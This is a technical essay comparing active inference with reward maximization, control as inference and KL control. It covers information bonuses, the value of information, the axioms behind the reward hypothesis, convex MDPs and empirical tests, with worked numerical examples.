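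Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues also conclude that sophisticated inference will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks that call for maximizing reward. The theorems imply only that sophisticated inference is at least as good in the limit. The size of its advantage depends on how much the agent will learn or see along the way, and on whether replanning after each step corrects the standard scheme's mistakes. The earlier results from the maze with the cue are evidence that the advantage can be large.

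### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers also turn decisions into inference, using a method they call control as inference. The designer adds a yes-or-no "optimality variable" to the agent's model for each time step, shifts the rewards so that none is above zero, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(λR). The agent assumes that every optimality variable is "yes" and infers which actions it probably took.

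With the two feeding sites and λ = 1, an agent that starts with no preference between the actions infers a 73% probability that it went to the better site, then chooses that site with the same probability. The preference distribution in the active inference version of the problem has the same probabilities, but here they apply to the agent's actions.

Over several steps, the same reasoning leads to what Rosas and colleagues call the soft Bellman equation. Without discounting, it is

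V(s) = (1/λ) ln Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(λ[R(s, a) + E[V(s′)]]),

where π₀ is a default policy, often one that picks actions uniformly at random. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. The ordinary Bellman equation takes the value of the best action, and this one takes a kind of average that leans toward the better actions, more strongly as λ grows.

In the example with two rooms, reaching a room is worth 0.62 when λ = 1, because the agent will make the wrong move there 27% of the time. This is only slightly more than the corridor's 0.6, so the agent chooses A 50.5% of the time. When λ = 10, a room is worth 0.93 and the agent chooses A 96% of the time. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing A approaches 1, so control as inference, sophisticated inference and ordinary reward maximization all lead to the same choice.

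An agent that supposes it will succeed can easily become too optimistic. If a gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and λ = 1, an agent that has taken the gamble and learns that its optimality variable was "yes" should believe that it won with 88% probability. This inference about the past is correct, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to gamble. The usual remedy is to fix the agent's beliefs about the odds at their true values, so that supposing success can change only its beliefs about its own actions. The soft Bellman equation does this by taking an ordinary average over next states.

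### KL control

KL control is a closely related method, in which the agent pays a penalty for departing from its default behavior. It maximizes

expected return − (1/λ) KL[P_π ‖ P₀],

where P_π is the distribution of sequences of states and actions under the agent's policy and P₀ is the distribution under the default policy. Rosas and colleagues show that the soft Bellman equation solves this problem, and that a uniform default policy gives the objective used in control as inference.

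Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, say that active inference is equivalent to KL control when the agent can see the state. This is true if KL control means making future states match any target distribution the designer chooses. But reweighting the default behavior, P₀ × exp(λ × return), usually gives a different target from the preference distribution derived from the reward alone. P₀ already contains the randomness of the world, so the agent gets no bonus for that randomness, and the penalty for departing from P₀ applies only to its choice of actions. With a uniform default policy, control as inference therefore gives a bonus for unpredictable actions, whereas active inference gives one for unpredictable states.

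This changes what the agents do at the feeding sites when λ = 1. If the only choices are the direct path and the forking path, a control-as-inference agent takes the direct path 57% of the time. An active inference agent that picks plans with probability proportional to exp(−G) takes it 42% of the time, because it counts the forking path's randomness as an advantage. Both frequencies approach 100% as λ grows.

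### Where value enters the model

Millidge and colleagues identify three differences between active inference and control as inference. First, active inference usually finds a plan, while control as inference finds a policy. Second, active inference was designed for hidden states, and control as inference for visible ones. Third, control as inference encodes value in optimality variables added to the agent's model, whereas active inference encodes it in the model's own distribution over observations. Millidge and colleagues remove the first two differences by rewriting each theory in the style of the other, but they think the third makes it impossible to unify the theories.

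Whether active inference rewards information about hidden states depends on where the goal is encoded. Moving the goal from p̃(o), the distribution over observations, to p̃(o|s), the distribution over observations given the state, gives active inference the same objective that control as inference has in a world with visible states. A penalty then replaces the reward for information. It measures the divergence between the agent's belief about the state and what its model of the world's dynamics predicts. This change has been presented as a contrast between maximizing an information gain and minimizing one. But designers of control as inference usually set the belief equal to the prediction, which makes the penalty zero, so the usual version is indifferent to information for its own sake.

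A designer can move from one theory to the other by changing the objective, although the agent may then act differently. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) finds that replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the future makes the objective of active inference identical to that of control as inference, except for one term for the ambiguity of observations. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with hidden states and derives an equivalent of active inference.

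Millidge and colleagues also draw the philosophical conclusion that control as inference keeps a true model of the world separate from the agent's goals, as mainstream machine learning does, while an active inference agent has a biased model that predicts it will get what it wants. This description fits the car that expected to reach the top of the hill, but it is less true of active inference programs that keep predictions and preferences separate. Control as inference does not guarantee unbiased beliefs either, since the gambler that supposes success believes it won 88% of the time. In both theories, the designer has to keep the agent's goals from distorting its predictions.

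## Is curiosity what separates active inference from reward maximization?

An agent that minimizes expected free energy will give up some reward for information unless its preferences are very strong. Advocates often call this the main advantage of active inference, arguing that reward maximizers have no principled reason to explore. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), for example, states that information has no intrinsic value in an ordinary POMDP, so exploration has to come from the planning horizon or an added bonus. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) similarly describes state-dependent rewards as dealing with uncertainty only indirectly. Both descriptions are accurate, but an agent can have a good reason to explore without valuing information for its own sake.

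### Exploring for the sake of reward

The Bayes-optimal policy takes into account what the agent will learn from its actions. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where every meal gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a nearby bush has a reward of −5, and the bush has a 10% chance of being the better place to eat. If it isn't, the caterpillar can return to the weed and stay there.

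Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good bush gives 60 a meal, an empty one gives nothing, and crawling back also has a reward of −5. A wasted trip takes three steps and leaves the caterpillar 73 worse off than if it had stayed. On a successful trip, it loses 26 on the way and then gains an extra 39 a meal. With a 90% chance of a wasted trip and a 10% chance of a successful one, the trip is worthwhile if the caterpillar can expect at least 18 meals on a good bush. A caterpillar with less time should stay where it is, even though it may never discover the better food. Lidayan and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal agent does not always explore enough to find the best policy for its world.

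A reward maximizer never expects to lose by getting free information that it can use as it likes. The mathematical reason is that the optimal value is a convex function of belief, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains for problems with a finite horizon. In the medical example, if p is the probability that the patient is sick, the best expected reward is the larger of 0 and 21p − 1, which is flat up to p = 4.8% and rises after that. The test turns a belief of 1% into either 6% or 0.06%, which still average 1% when weighted by how often they occur. Because the function only bends upward, the average best expected reward after the test cannot be lower than the best expected reward before it.

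Programs trained only to maximize reward sometimes learn to explore. The experiments that test this use meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a program on many related tasks so that it learns how to approach a new one. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, found that agents trained this way on reward alone learned to explore, but not when the tasks had no recurring structure or the agent had no memory. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that leading meta-reinforcement learning methods get stuck without exploring when exploration means giving up reward early on. He instead trained one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. Norman's result is a good practical argument for rewarding exploration separately, but it doesn't show that the optimal policy lacks curiosity, only that training can fail to find that policy.

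### The value of information

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to resolve their uncertainty. In the medical example, a doctor who always knew who was sick would treat only the 1% who need it, for an expected reward of 0.20. Without that knowledge, the best choice is to treat nobody, for a reward of 0, so perfect information is worth 0.20.

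An imperfect observation o is worth

Σ_o p(o) max_a E[R(s, a)|o] − max_a E[R(s, a)],

which is about 0.04 for the test. This value can't be negative, since the doctor can always ignore the result. It is zero if no result would change the decision. A test that could raise the probability of sickness from 1% to 4%, but never higher, would be informative and still worth nothing, because treatment only pays above 4.8%.

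Wei extends the definition to sequences of decisions by comparing two planners that have the same reward. With b for the current belief, they value an action as follows:

Open-loop: Q_open(b, a) = E_b[R(s, a)] + γ V_open(b′)

Closed-loop: Q(b, a) = E_b[R(s, a)] + γ Σ_o p(o|b, a) V(b′_o)

Here b′ is the agent's prediction of the next state without any new observation, and b′_o is its belief after observing o. The difference between Q and Q_open is the value of being able to act on later observations.

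Wei also relates this value to information gain. For a single decision, an observation is worth at most R_max √(2 × information gain), where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. The medical test has an information gain of 0.016 and R_max is 20, so the limit is about 3.6, far above the true value of 0.04. Information gain therefore limits how much an observation can be worth, but even an observation that reveals a great deal may be worth nothing. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of watching television, which may teach an agent many things that never help it get reward. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because it leaves less to search.

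### What the bonus makes up for

Wei shows that standard active inference solves a decision problem over beliefs that differs from the Bayes-optimal agent's in two ways, its information bonus and its open-loop planning. Separating these differences gives four kinds of agent:

| What the agent maximizes | Open-loop planning | Closed-loop planning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Naive reward maximizer | Bayes-optimal policy |
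| Expected reward plus information gain | Standard active inference | Sophisticated inference |

All four update their beliefs when real observations arrive. Open-loop planning undervalues informative actions, and the bonus partly corrects for this, as it did with the sign and the two doors.

Wei's main theorem compares how much reward the two open-loop agents can lose relative to the Bayes-optimal policy:

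Loss without the bonus ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I/(1 − γ)²

Loss with the bonus ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I/(1 − γ)² − (C + 1) I/(1 − γ)

I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. ε measures how much the naive agent's valuations conflict with that policy's choices. C is an upper limit on how much more often either agent reaches any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does.

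One of the theorem's strong assumptions is that the expected information gain, I, is at least 2 at every step under every policy compared. Wei needs this because the benefit of closed-loop planning is bounded in terms of √(2I) and the bonus is I, and √(2I) is no larger than I only when I is at least 2. But a yes-or-no observation can supply at most ln 2 = 0.693, so the theorem covers neither the medical test nor the sign. Even if the hidden state were one of 1,000 fixed possibilities, there would be only ln 1000 = 6.9 to learn, enough for three steps, so the assumption fits only a world that keeps producing new uncertainty.

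Wei also assumes that active inference does no worse than the naive agent on the measure ε, because the bonus encourages information seeking. This is plausible, but it assumes part of what the comparison is supposed to establish. He further assumes that preferences are strong enough for the reward gained from an observation to outweigh the reduction in what is left to learn. Wei calls the bounds and the assumptions about the two agents' behavior conservative.

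The improvement in the bound is small, too. Observations that carry this much information are hard to predict, so their average log probability under any preference distribution is −2 or lower, which makes R_max at least 2. With γ = 0.99, the bonus then reduces the second term of the bound by at most 0.5%.

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss. If one investment can lose at most $100 and another at most $99, the second may still lose more. Wei's summary, that expected free energy "approximates the Bayes optimal RL policy", is therefore stronger than the theorem. The analysis does explain why the bonus often helps open-loop planners.

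That justification for the bonus does not apply to sophisticated inference, which already plans to use what it learns. Each action's score therefore includes the reward that information will bring, even before the bonus is added. If sophisticated inference planned exactly and maximized reward alone, it would be the Bayes-optimal policy, which already has the highest possible expected reward, so adding the bonus could only break ties or reduce that reward.

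It can also make uncertainty attractive. Wei proves that expected information gain is a concave function of belief, so a mixture of two beliefs offers at least as much expected gain as the two offer on average. An agent that already knows how a coin landed gains no information by looking, but one that considers heads and tails equally likely can gain 0.693 nats. Wei warns that too low a λ may distract such an agent from its task.

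### The useless coin

The two theories predict different choices between two levers, even for agents that plan perfectly. Lever A pays 1. Lever B pays 0.8 and reveals how a hidden coin landed. The coin affects nothing else, now or later, and the agent doesn't care whether it landed heads or tails.

A reward maximizer pulls A, because the information about the coin has no value in Howard's sense. For an active inference agent, the scores apart from a shared constant are λ for A and 0.8λ + ln 2 for B. It pulls B whenever

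λ < ln 2/0.2 ≈ 3.47.

Sophisticated inference has the same threshold, since it has no later decisions to plan. If the coin stays as it is, the agent gives up 0.2 once and then has nothing more to learn. If someone flips the coin again before every pull, the agent chooses B every time and gives up 20 over 100 pulls.

The agent is even more drawn to a useless fact that has more possible values. If B reveals a random number between 1 and 1,000 instead of a coin flip, the threshold rises to ln 1000/0.2, or about 34.5. A designer can prevent this by leaving the number out of the agent's hidden states, so that the agent treats it as noise with no epistemic value, but then the designer has to decide in advance which facts matter. A reward maximizer that models the number can work out for itself that the number is irrelevant.

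If the rewards express everything the designer wants, pulling B is a waste. A reward maximizer can also hedge against the possibility that a seemingly useless fact will turn out to matter. If it assigns a 1% chance that knowing the coin flip will later bring it a reward of 30, the information is worth 0.3 and it will pull B. But the example stipulates that there is no such chance.

The better defense is that the agent values knowledge for its own sake. On this view, B is the correct choice for an agent that values knowing how the coin landed at more than 0.2, just as someone may reasonably pay for a history book that will never earn them anything. Wei leans this way when he suggests that "Bayes-optimal" could cover maximizing information gain as well as utility, as in the statistical design of experiments. Experiments can help show whether people value knowledge this way, but they cannot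 show that a machine built for some other purpose should. For such a machine, the criticism that choosing B is wasteful seems right.

In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to build curiosity into an agent. Their agent maximizes β times information gain, minus expected regret. The coefficient β sets how curious the agent is, and regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best one. They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth if, among other conditions, β is at least the smallest ratio of expected regret to information gain among the available actions. The Bayes-optimal policy has no such guarantee, as the short-lived caterpillar shows.

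In the lever example, B has a regret of 0.2 and an information gain of ln 2, while A has zero for both, so its ratio is undefined. The condition therefore requires β to be at least 0.2/ln 2, which is the same threshold as λ = 3.47 because β corresponds to 1/λ. But the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn about the coin, because it also requires false hypotheses to predict more regret, on average, than the true one, and hypotheses about a useless coin all predict the same regret. So the guarantee supports curiosity about facts that affect the task. Li and colleagues also derive a bound on total regret that increases with β, and warn that too much curiosity leads to unnecessary exploration.

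### Rewards for knowledge in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also designed rewards that make an agent seek information. In 2010, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. In a ρ-POMDP, a reward ρ(b) can depend on the agent's belief. They wanted to cover problems such as reducing uncertainty about the state, which they say state-dependent rewards cannot model. They also proved that if ρ is convex, the value function is too, which preserves a useful property of ordinary POMDPs.

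If ρ is the negative entropy of the belief, the agent is rewarded more the more certain it is, and for as long as it stays certain, whereas if ρ is information gain, the agent is rewarded only for becoming more certain. Negative entropy is convex and information gain is not, and Wei suggests that an agent rewarded for negative entropy may be less easily distracted.

Cooper and Velasquez prove that sophisticated inference is a ρ-POMDP in which the bonus is expected information gain with a weight of 1. Their proof covers undiscounted problems where the agent gathers information about a hidden state without changing it, as a medical scan does but a biopsy does not. So, at least in these problems, an agent with an information bonus is still doing reinforcement learning in this broader sense.

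They also argue that active inference removes the need to tune the weight, because it measures both parts of the score in the same units. This is unconvincing because they use the task's reward directly, which amounts to setting the weight λ to 1, so the balance still depends on the units of reward. In one of their games, the agent has to find the best of four arms, which gives a reward of 10 while the others give 1. An inspection has a reward of −0.5 and gives a correct reading 80% of the time. The agent earned 6.27 on average with a weight of 1, and 3.78 with a weight of 100, which has the same effect on its choices as dividing all the rewards by 100.

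In the same game, a closed-loop planner with no bonus found the best arm 69.6% of the time and earned 5.65, while the agent with a bonus weight of 1 found it 87.3% of the time. Both planned only two steps ahead, too few to account for the combined benefit of several inspections. The bonus partly makes up for this short horizon, so the result doesn't contradict the argument that the bonus is unnecessary. In another game, where both planned six steps ahead, each chose correctly 99.5% of the time.

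The bonus doesn't always raise the reward of a short-sighted planner. When the agents had to inspect eight components for faults, the bonus increased the share of correct diagnoses from 73.0% to 87.9% but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 random problems with two hidden states. Giving the bonus a weight of 1 came close to the best achievable reward in 9% of these problems when the agent looked one step ahead, and in 32% when it looked three steps ahead.

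Lidayan and colleagues show how to give an agent a bonus for information without changing its goal. The bonus at each step is γφ(after) − φ(before), where φ is any measure of what the agent knows, such as the negative entropy of its belief. They prove that bonuses of this form, and no others, are guaranteed to leave the Bayes-optimal policy optimal.

Suppose the agent with the two levers plays forever with γ = 0.9 and the coin is never flipped again. If it learns how the coin landed, it gets a bonus of 0.693 at once and nothing afterward. If it never learns, it gets 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.069 at every step, and the discounted total is also 0.693. The bonus therefore gives it no reason to pull B. Lidayan and colleagues note that ordinary information gain has this form when γ = 1. But in a game that ends after one pull, the bonus is 0.693 for B and zero for A, so ordinary information gain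 still changes the choice.

Information-directed sampling takes relevance into account more directly. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, developed it for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. At each step, the agent chooses so as to minimize

Ψ = (expected regret)²/(expected information gain about which action is best).

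They prove that if Ψ never exceeds some limit, the expected total regret over T choices is at most √(limit × H × T), where H is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which action is best.

This agent pulls lever A because it already knows that A gives more reward. The coin therefore can't help it choose between the levers, and pulling B would have a regret of 0.2 without providing relevant information. The agent's choices also don't depend on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies Ψ by 10,000 for every option and leaves their order unchanged. Cooper and Velasquez did not test their agent against information-directed sampling, although they say the comparison would be informative. The method is not a substitute for Bayes-optimal planning, because it weighs regret and information one step at a time and can miss an observation that is useful only in combination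 with later ones.

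## Can every goal in active inference be written as a reward?

A reward that depends on an agent's beliefs can reward it for gaining information, so curiosity alone does not refute the reward hypothesis. But active inference also allows a different kind of goal. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes agents that minimize expected free energy to keep their states matched to a target distribution. Such an agent's goal is for outcomes to occur with particular probabilities, and it isn't obvious that any reward for the outcomes themselves could give it that goal.

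### Maximizing and matching

Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms each day and can see which room it is in. Its preference distribution gives the first room 0.7 and the second 0.3. If it enters the first room with probability d, its expected log preference is

d ln 0.7 + (1 − d) ln 0.3 = −1.204 + 0.847d.

This is a straight line in d, so it is highest at one end. The KL divergence of the agent's behavior from its preferences is

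d ln(d/0.7) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/0.3),

which is a curve with its lowest point at d = 0.7.

| Probability of the first room | Expected log preference (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 50% | −0.780 | 0.087 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.000 |
| 100% | −0.357 | 0.357 |

An agent that maximizes expected log preference always enters the first room, while an agent that minimizes the KL divergence enters it 70% of the time.

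*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) describes the difference in general terms. Let d(s, a) be how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there. The expected reward is the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in these frequencies. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies never randomizes. But for some convex functions of the frequencies, every best policy randomizes, so no fixed reward has the same best policies. In the two-room example, if one room has a higher reward, the agent should always go there. If the rewards are equal, the 70/30 mixture is among the best policies, but so is every other policy.

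Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the two kinds of goal evidence objectives and divergence objectives. When they tried both on a target distribution with two humps, the evidence objective produced a single sharp peak, while the divergence objective reproduced the target almost exactly. They also say that an evidence objective tries to keep the agent's possible futures as narrow as possible, because expected log preference equals minus the KL divergence minus the entropy of the outcomes. This claim is too strong, because the KL divergence contains the same entropy with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. If the agent preferred both rooms equally, its expected log preference would be −0.693 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to narrow its possible futures.

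### Which agents match their preferences?

In the two-room example, the expected free energy G is 0.357 for the plan of entering the first room and 1.204 for the plan of entering the second. As at the feeding sites, an agent that samples plans in proportion to exp(−G) matches its preferences exactly, while an agent that takes the plan with the lowest G enters the first room every time. Cooper and Velasquez use the second rule and point out that sampling approaches it as G is multiplied by an ever larger factor. Multiplying G by 2 already raises the probability of entering the first room to 84%.

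Sampling does not always produce a match, though. If two corridors lead to the second room and the agent counts each as a separate plan, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and it enters the first room only 54% of the time. Taking the best plan doesn't always maximize expected log preference either, because the randomness can come from the world, as it did with the forking path to the feeding sites.

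### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They count one policy as better than another if, from some length onward, the agent always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. They then ask which orderings a reward can reproduce. Four of the requirements come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

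- Completeness: given any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An ordering satisfies these four axioms if and only if it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility u of the whole history.

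The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about adding the same first step t to two different futures. The step can shrink the difference in value between the futures by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it cannot reverse which one is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if the utility can be written as

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is the ordinary return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

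An agent that matches a distribution violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose option A is entering the first room for certain and option B is entering the second for certain. The agent prefers A, because A has a KL divergence of 0.357 and B has one of 1.204. Suppose each option is then replaced with a lottery that gives the original option 30% of the time and A the other 70%. The first lottery is still A, with a divergence of 0.357. The second leads to the first room 70% of the time and the second room 30% of the time, which matches the target distribution exactly. Its divergence is zero, so the agent now prefers the lottery that contains B. The other three axioms hold, because the KL divergence assigns every distribution a single finite number that varies continuously with the odds. Because independence fails, even a reward that depends on the entire history cannot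 express this goal.

Independence also fails in some standard reinforcement learning problems. Bowling and colleagues discuss constrained problems, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit. In an invented example, a courier robot makes 10 deliveries using 8 units of energy on a fast day, and 4 deliveries using 2 units on a slow day. It may use at most 5 units a day on average, so being slow every day is better than being fast every day, which breaks the limit. But an even lottery between fast and slow days gives 7 deliveries for 5 units on average, which is better than being slow every day.

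Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals. A defender of the reward hypothesis could likewise refuse to count matching a distribution as a goal. One argument for this is that an agent trying to match a distribution has trouble carrying out its own plan. Suppose it flips a weighted coin to choose a room. Once the coin has landed, going to the chosen room has a divergence of 0.357 or 1.204, depending on the room, whereas flipping again has a divergence of zero. If flipping carries no penalty and the agent can always reconsider, it will flip forever. It can avoid this by committing to a policy in advance, as the agents of Milosevic and colleagues do for a whole episode. A reward maximizer doesn't need to commit in advance.

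Still, people sometimes have good reasons to prefer a lottery to any of its outcomes. A parent with one piece of candy and two children may prefer flipping a coin to picking a child, because the flip gives each child an equal chance. Such a reason is harder to find for the agent with the two rooms. It may sometimes need the second room because the food is there, but then it should keep track of when it last ate rather than choose a room at random.

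### Goals that only need memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study goals that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They define one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which fixes an action for every state. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more reward from the starting state than every unacceptable one.

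One of their examples is a grid where the state is the agent's position and the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A simpler one has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, and let V(1,2) be the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Each state's action contributes its own amount to the total, so

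V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

The two acceptable policies on the left therefore cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones on the right.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed as a reward, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

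The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which forbids the first step from reversing a preference. After action 1 in the first state, the agent should prefer action 2 in the second, and after action 2 it should prefer action 1. This is easy to fix by including the previous action in the state and rewarding the agent for choosing a different one.

The same repair works for some versions of the two-room goal. If the agent should spend seven days out of every ten in the first room, a designer can give it a reward of 1 at the end of each ten-day period in which it does so. The agent must count the days, but it doesn't have to randomize. If it doesn't randomize, its location each day is certain, so its average daily KL divergence is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. An agent that flips the weighted coin every day has a daily divergence of zero, but will often spend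 more or fewer than seven days in the first room.

Milosevic and colleagues encounter this ambiguity when they extend expected free energy to tasks that never end. The entropy of the agent's average distribution over time is generally higher than the average of its entropies at each step, so the two give different objectives. Even the average distribution includes what might have happened as well as what does. With discounting, an agent could still match 70/30 by flipping the coin once and staying in the chosen room forever. Friston's argument from persistence is about how a creature divides its time, which a reward with memory can express. The real counterexample to writing every goal as a reward is a goal about the probabilities themselves.

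### Rewards that change with the policy

Milosevic and colleagues hold the agent's model fixed and let the policy depend on the state. The expected free energy of an episode is then a linear function of the visit frequencies minus the entropy of the state at each time step. Because negative entropy is convex, the problem is a convex Markov decision process.

Since this problem has no ordinary value function, they solve it by running reinforcement learning repeatedly on a reward that changes with the policy. When the agent can see the state, the reward for arriving in state s at a given time is

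r(s) = ln p̃(s) − ln q(s) − 1,

where p̃(s) is the preference for that state and q(s) is how often the current policy reaches it at that time. States that the policy visits too rarely, relative to the preferences, therefore have higher rewards. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size and Q is the action's value under this reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. After this, it computes new frequencies and a new reward.

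In the two rooms, a policy that starts at 50% has rewards of 0.336 for the first room and −0.511 for the second, leaving out the constant. With η = 0.5, the probability of the first room rises to 60%, 65% and 68% over the first three rounds and approaches 70%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that if η = 2/(T(T + 1)) for an episode of T steps, the remaining gap in expected free energy is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds. The two-room example has T = 1, so η = 1 and the policy reaches 70% in a single round.

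They also tried the algorithm on a 5×5 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners and preferences that fell with distance from the goal. The algorithm spread the agent's planned visits across the grid. Without the entropy term, it sent the agent along a direct path to the goal.

Zahavy and colleagues show more generally that any algorithm for maximizing reward can serve as a subroutine for solving a convex problem. In each round, the algorithm can even choose a policy that never randomizes, because only the average of the policies has to converge. In the two rooms, the agent would always go to the room it had visited least relative to its preferences. Starting with the first room, it would choose rooms 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, visiting the first room seven times and the second three times.

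So reward is enough for solving the problem, as the paper's title says, but the goal is expressed by the rule that revises the reward, not by the reward itself. Once the policy reaches the 70/30 split, both rooms have exactly the same reward, so every policy maximizes it equally well.

### What counts as the state?

This problem has no ordinary value function, yet Cooper and Velasquez, like Wei, write expected free energy as a Bellman equation. They can do so partly because they define the state differently from Milosevic and colleagues. For Cooper, Velasquez and Wei, the state is the agent's belief, which together with the action determines the expected information gain. This gain can therefore be part of an ordinary reward, and the total is linear in how often the policy visits each combination of belief and action, even though the gain is a curved function of the belief. Milosevic and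 colleagues use the hidden state of the world, and take the entropy of its distribution as predicted from the start of the episode.

The formulations also have different objectives, though both are called expected free energy. In the two-room example, a belief-based agent scores each action separately. Each action leads to a known room, so there is no uncertainty to count, and the agent always enters the first room. The convex version counts the agent's own randomizing as part of the entropy, so its best policy is the 70/30 mixture.

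The convex version has a Bellman equation if we enlarge the state again, to the whole distribution over where the agent might be. Each action is then a choice of rule for acting in every state. With two rooms, the agent's action is the number d, its reward is minus the KL divergence, and an ordinary reward maximizer picks d = 0.7. Enlarging the state also removes the violation of independence, because entering the first room after choosing the lottery is now a different outcome from entering it after choosing that room outright.

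### What a richer reward costs

A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore answer each counterexample by adding something to the state. Bowling and colleagues note that if the first four axioms hold, the hypothesis is trivially true for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the utility of the history after the step minus the utility of the history before it. But an agent may not have enough memory to compute this reward. With two possible observations and two actions per step, there are more than a trillion possible histories after 20 steps, and learning the reward for one may not help with the others.

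Rewarding the choice of d requires more than memory. Two agents could see and do exactly the same things and receive different rewards because one chose the first room outright and the other entered it by chance, so an observer who saw only what happened could not assign the reward. The same method works for any goal that scores policies with a number, since a designer can treat the choice of a policy as one action and use the policy's score as the reward. If the reward hypothesis allows this, it rules out almost no goals. It also loses much of its practical use, because an agent that makes only one choice has no smaller decisions for the Bellman equation to separate.

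*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference ordering over policies, so two rewards mean the same thing if they order policies in the same way. Whether a notation can express a goal is then a separate question from how easily an algorithm can use it. Markov rewards became popular largely because they suit efficient planning algorithms, not because anyone had shown that they could express every goal.

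*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 notations for specifying objectives. One notation counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Many pairs are incomparable. For example, reward machines, which attach a small memory to the reward, and regularized reinforcement learning can each express some tasks that the other cannot. The most general notations can express everything that the notations below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimize in general.

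The reward hypothesis is therefore false if the reward has to be a fixed function of what the agent observes and does, because matching a distribution is a clear counterexample. The hypothesis holds for matching if the reward can also depend on the agent's policy, but then it amounts to little more than the claim that policies can be ranked. Convex Markov decision processes are a more useful compromise, because they can express goals that no fixed reward can, and reinforcement learning algorithms can still solve them. The counterexample matters less as preferences get stronger, because an agent that matches strong preferences will enter the first room nearly every time.

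## How do active inference programs perform against reinforcement learning?

Designers of active inference programs have often tested them against reinforcement learning programs, and the designers' own program usually wins. It may win because of its objective, but it may also win because it has a better model of the world, or because it plans and the other program doesn't. The most useful evidence is an ablation, in which the designers switch off one part of their program and run it again. If they switch off the information term in expected free energy, the program then usually maximizes reward with the same model and planner.

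### Early tests

Sajid and colleagues compared three agents on a modified version of Frozen Lake. The first used active inference. The second used Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and sometimes acted at random. The third learned a model of the lake and used Thompson sampling, drawing one possible world from its beliefs and acting as if that world were real.

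All three agents did well when the lake stayed the same. When it changed, Sajid and colleagues credit the active inference agent with Bayes-optimal behavior because it could plan as it went. They acknowledge that they could have included reinforcement learning methods that track a changing context, but did not. The advantage may therefore reflect what the agents could represent about change rather than their objectives.

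Sajid and colleagues also removed the reward. The active inference agent still sought information, and the Thompson sampling agent behaved much like it, but the Q-learning agent did not seek information. The difference apparently depended on whether an agent represented its own uncertainty. In another test, the active inference agent learned to prefer the outcomes it had experienced. Sajid and colleagues note that such an agent may settle into habits that look perverse from the standpoint of reward maximization, because they earn as little reward as possible.

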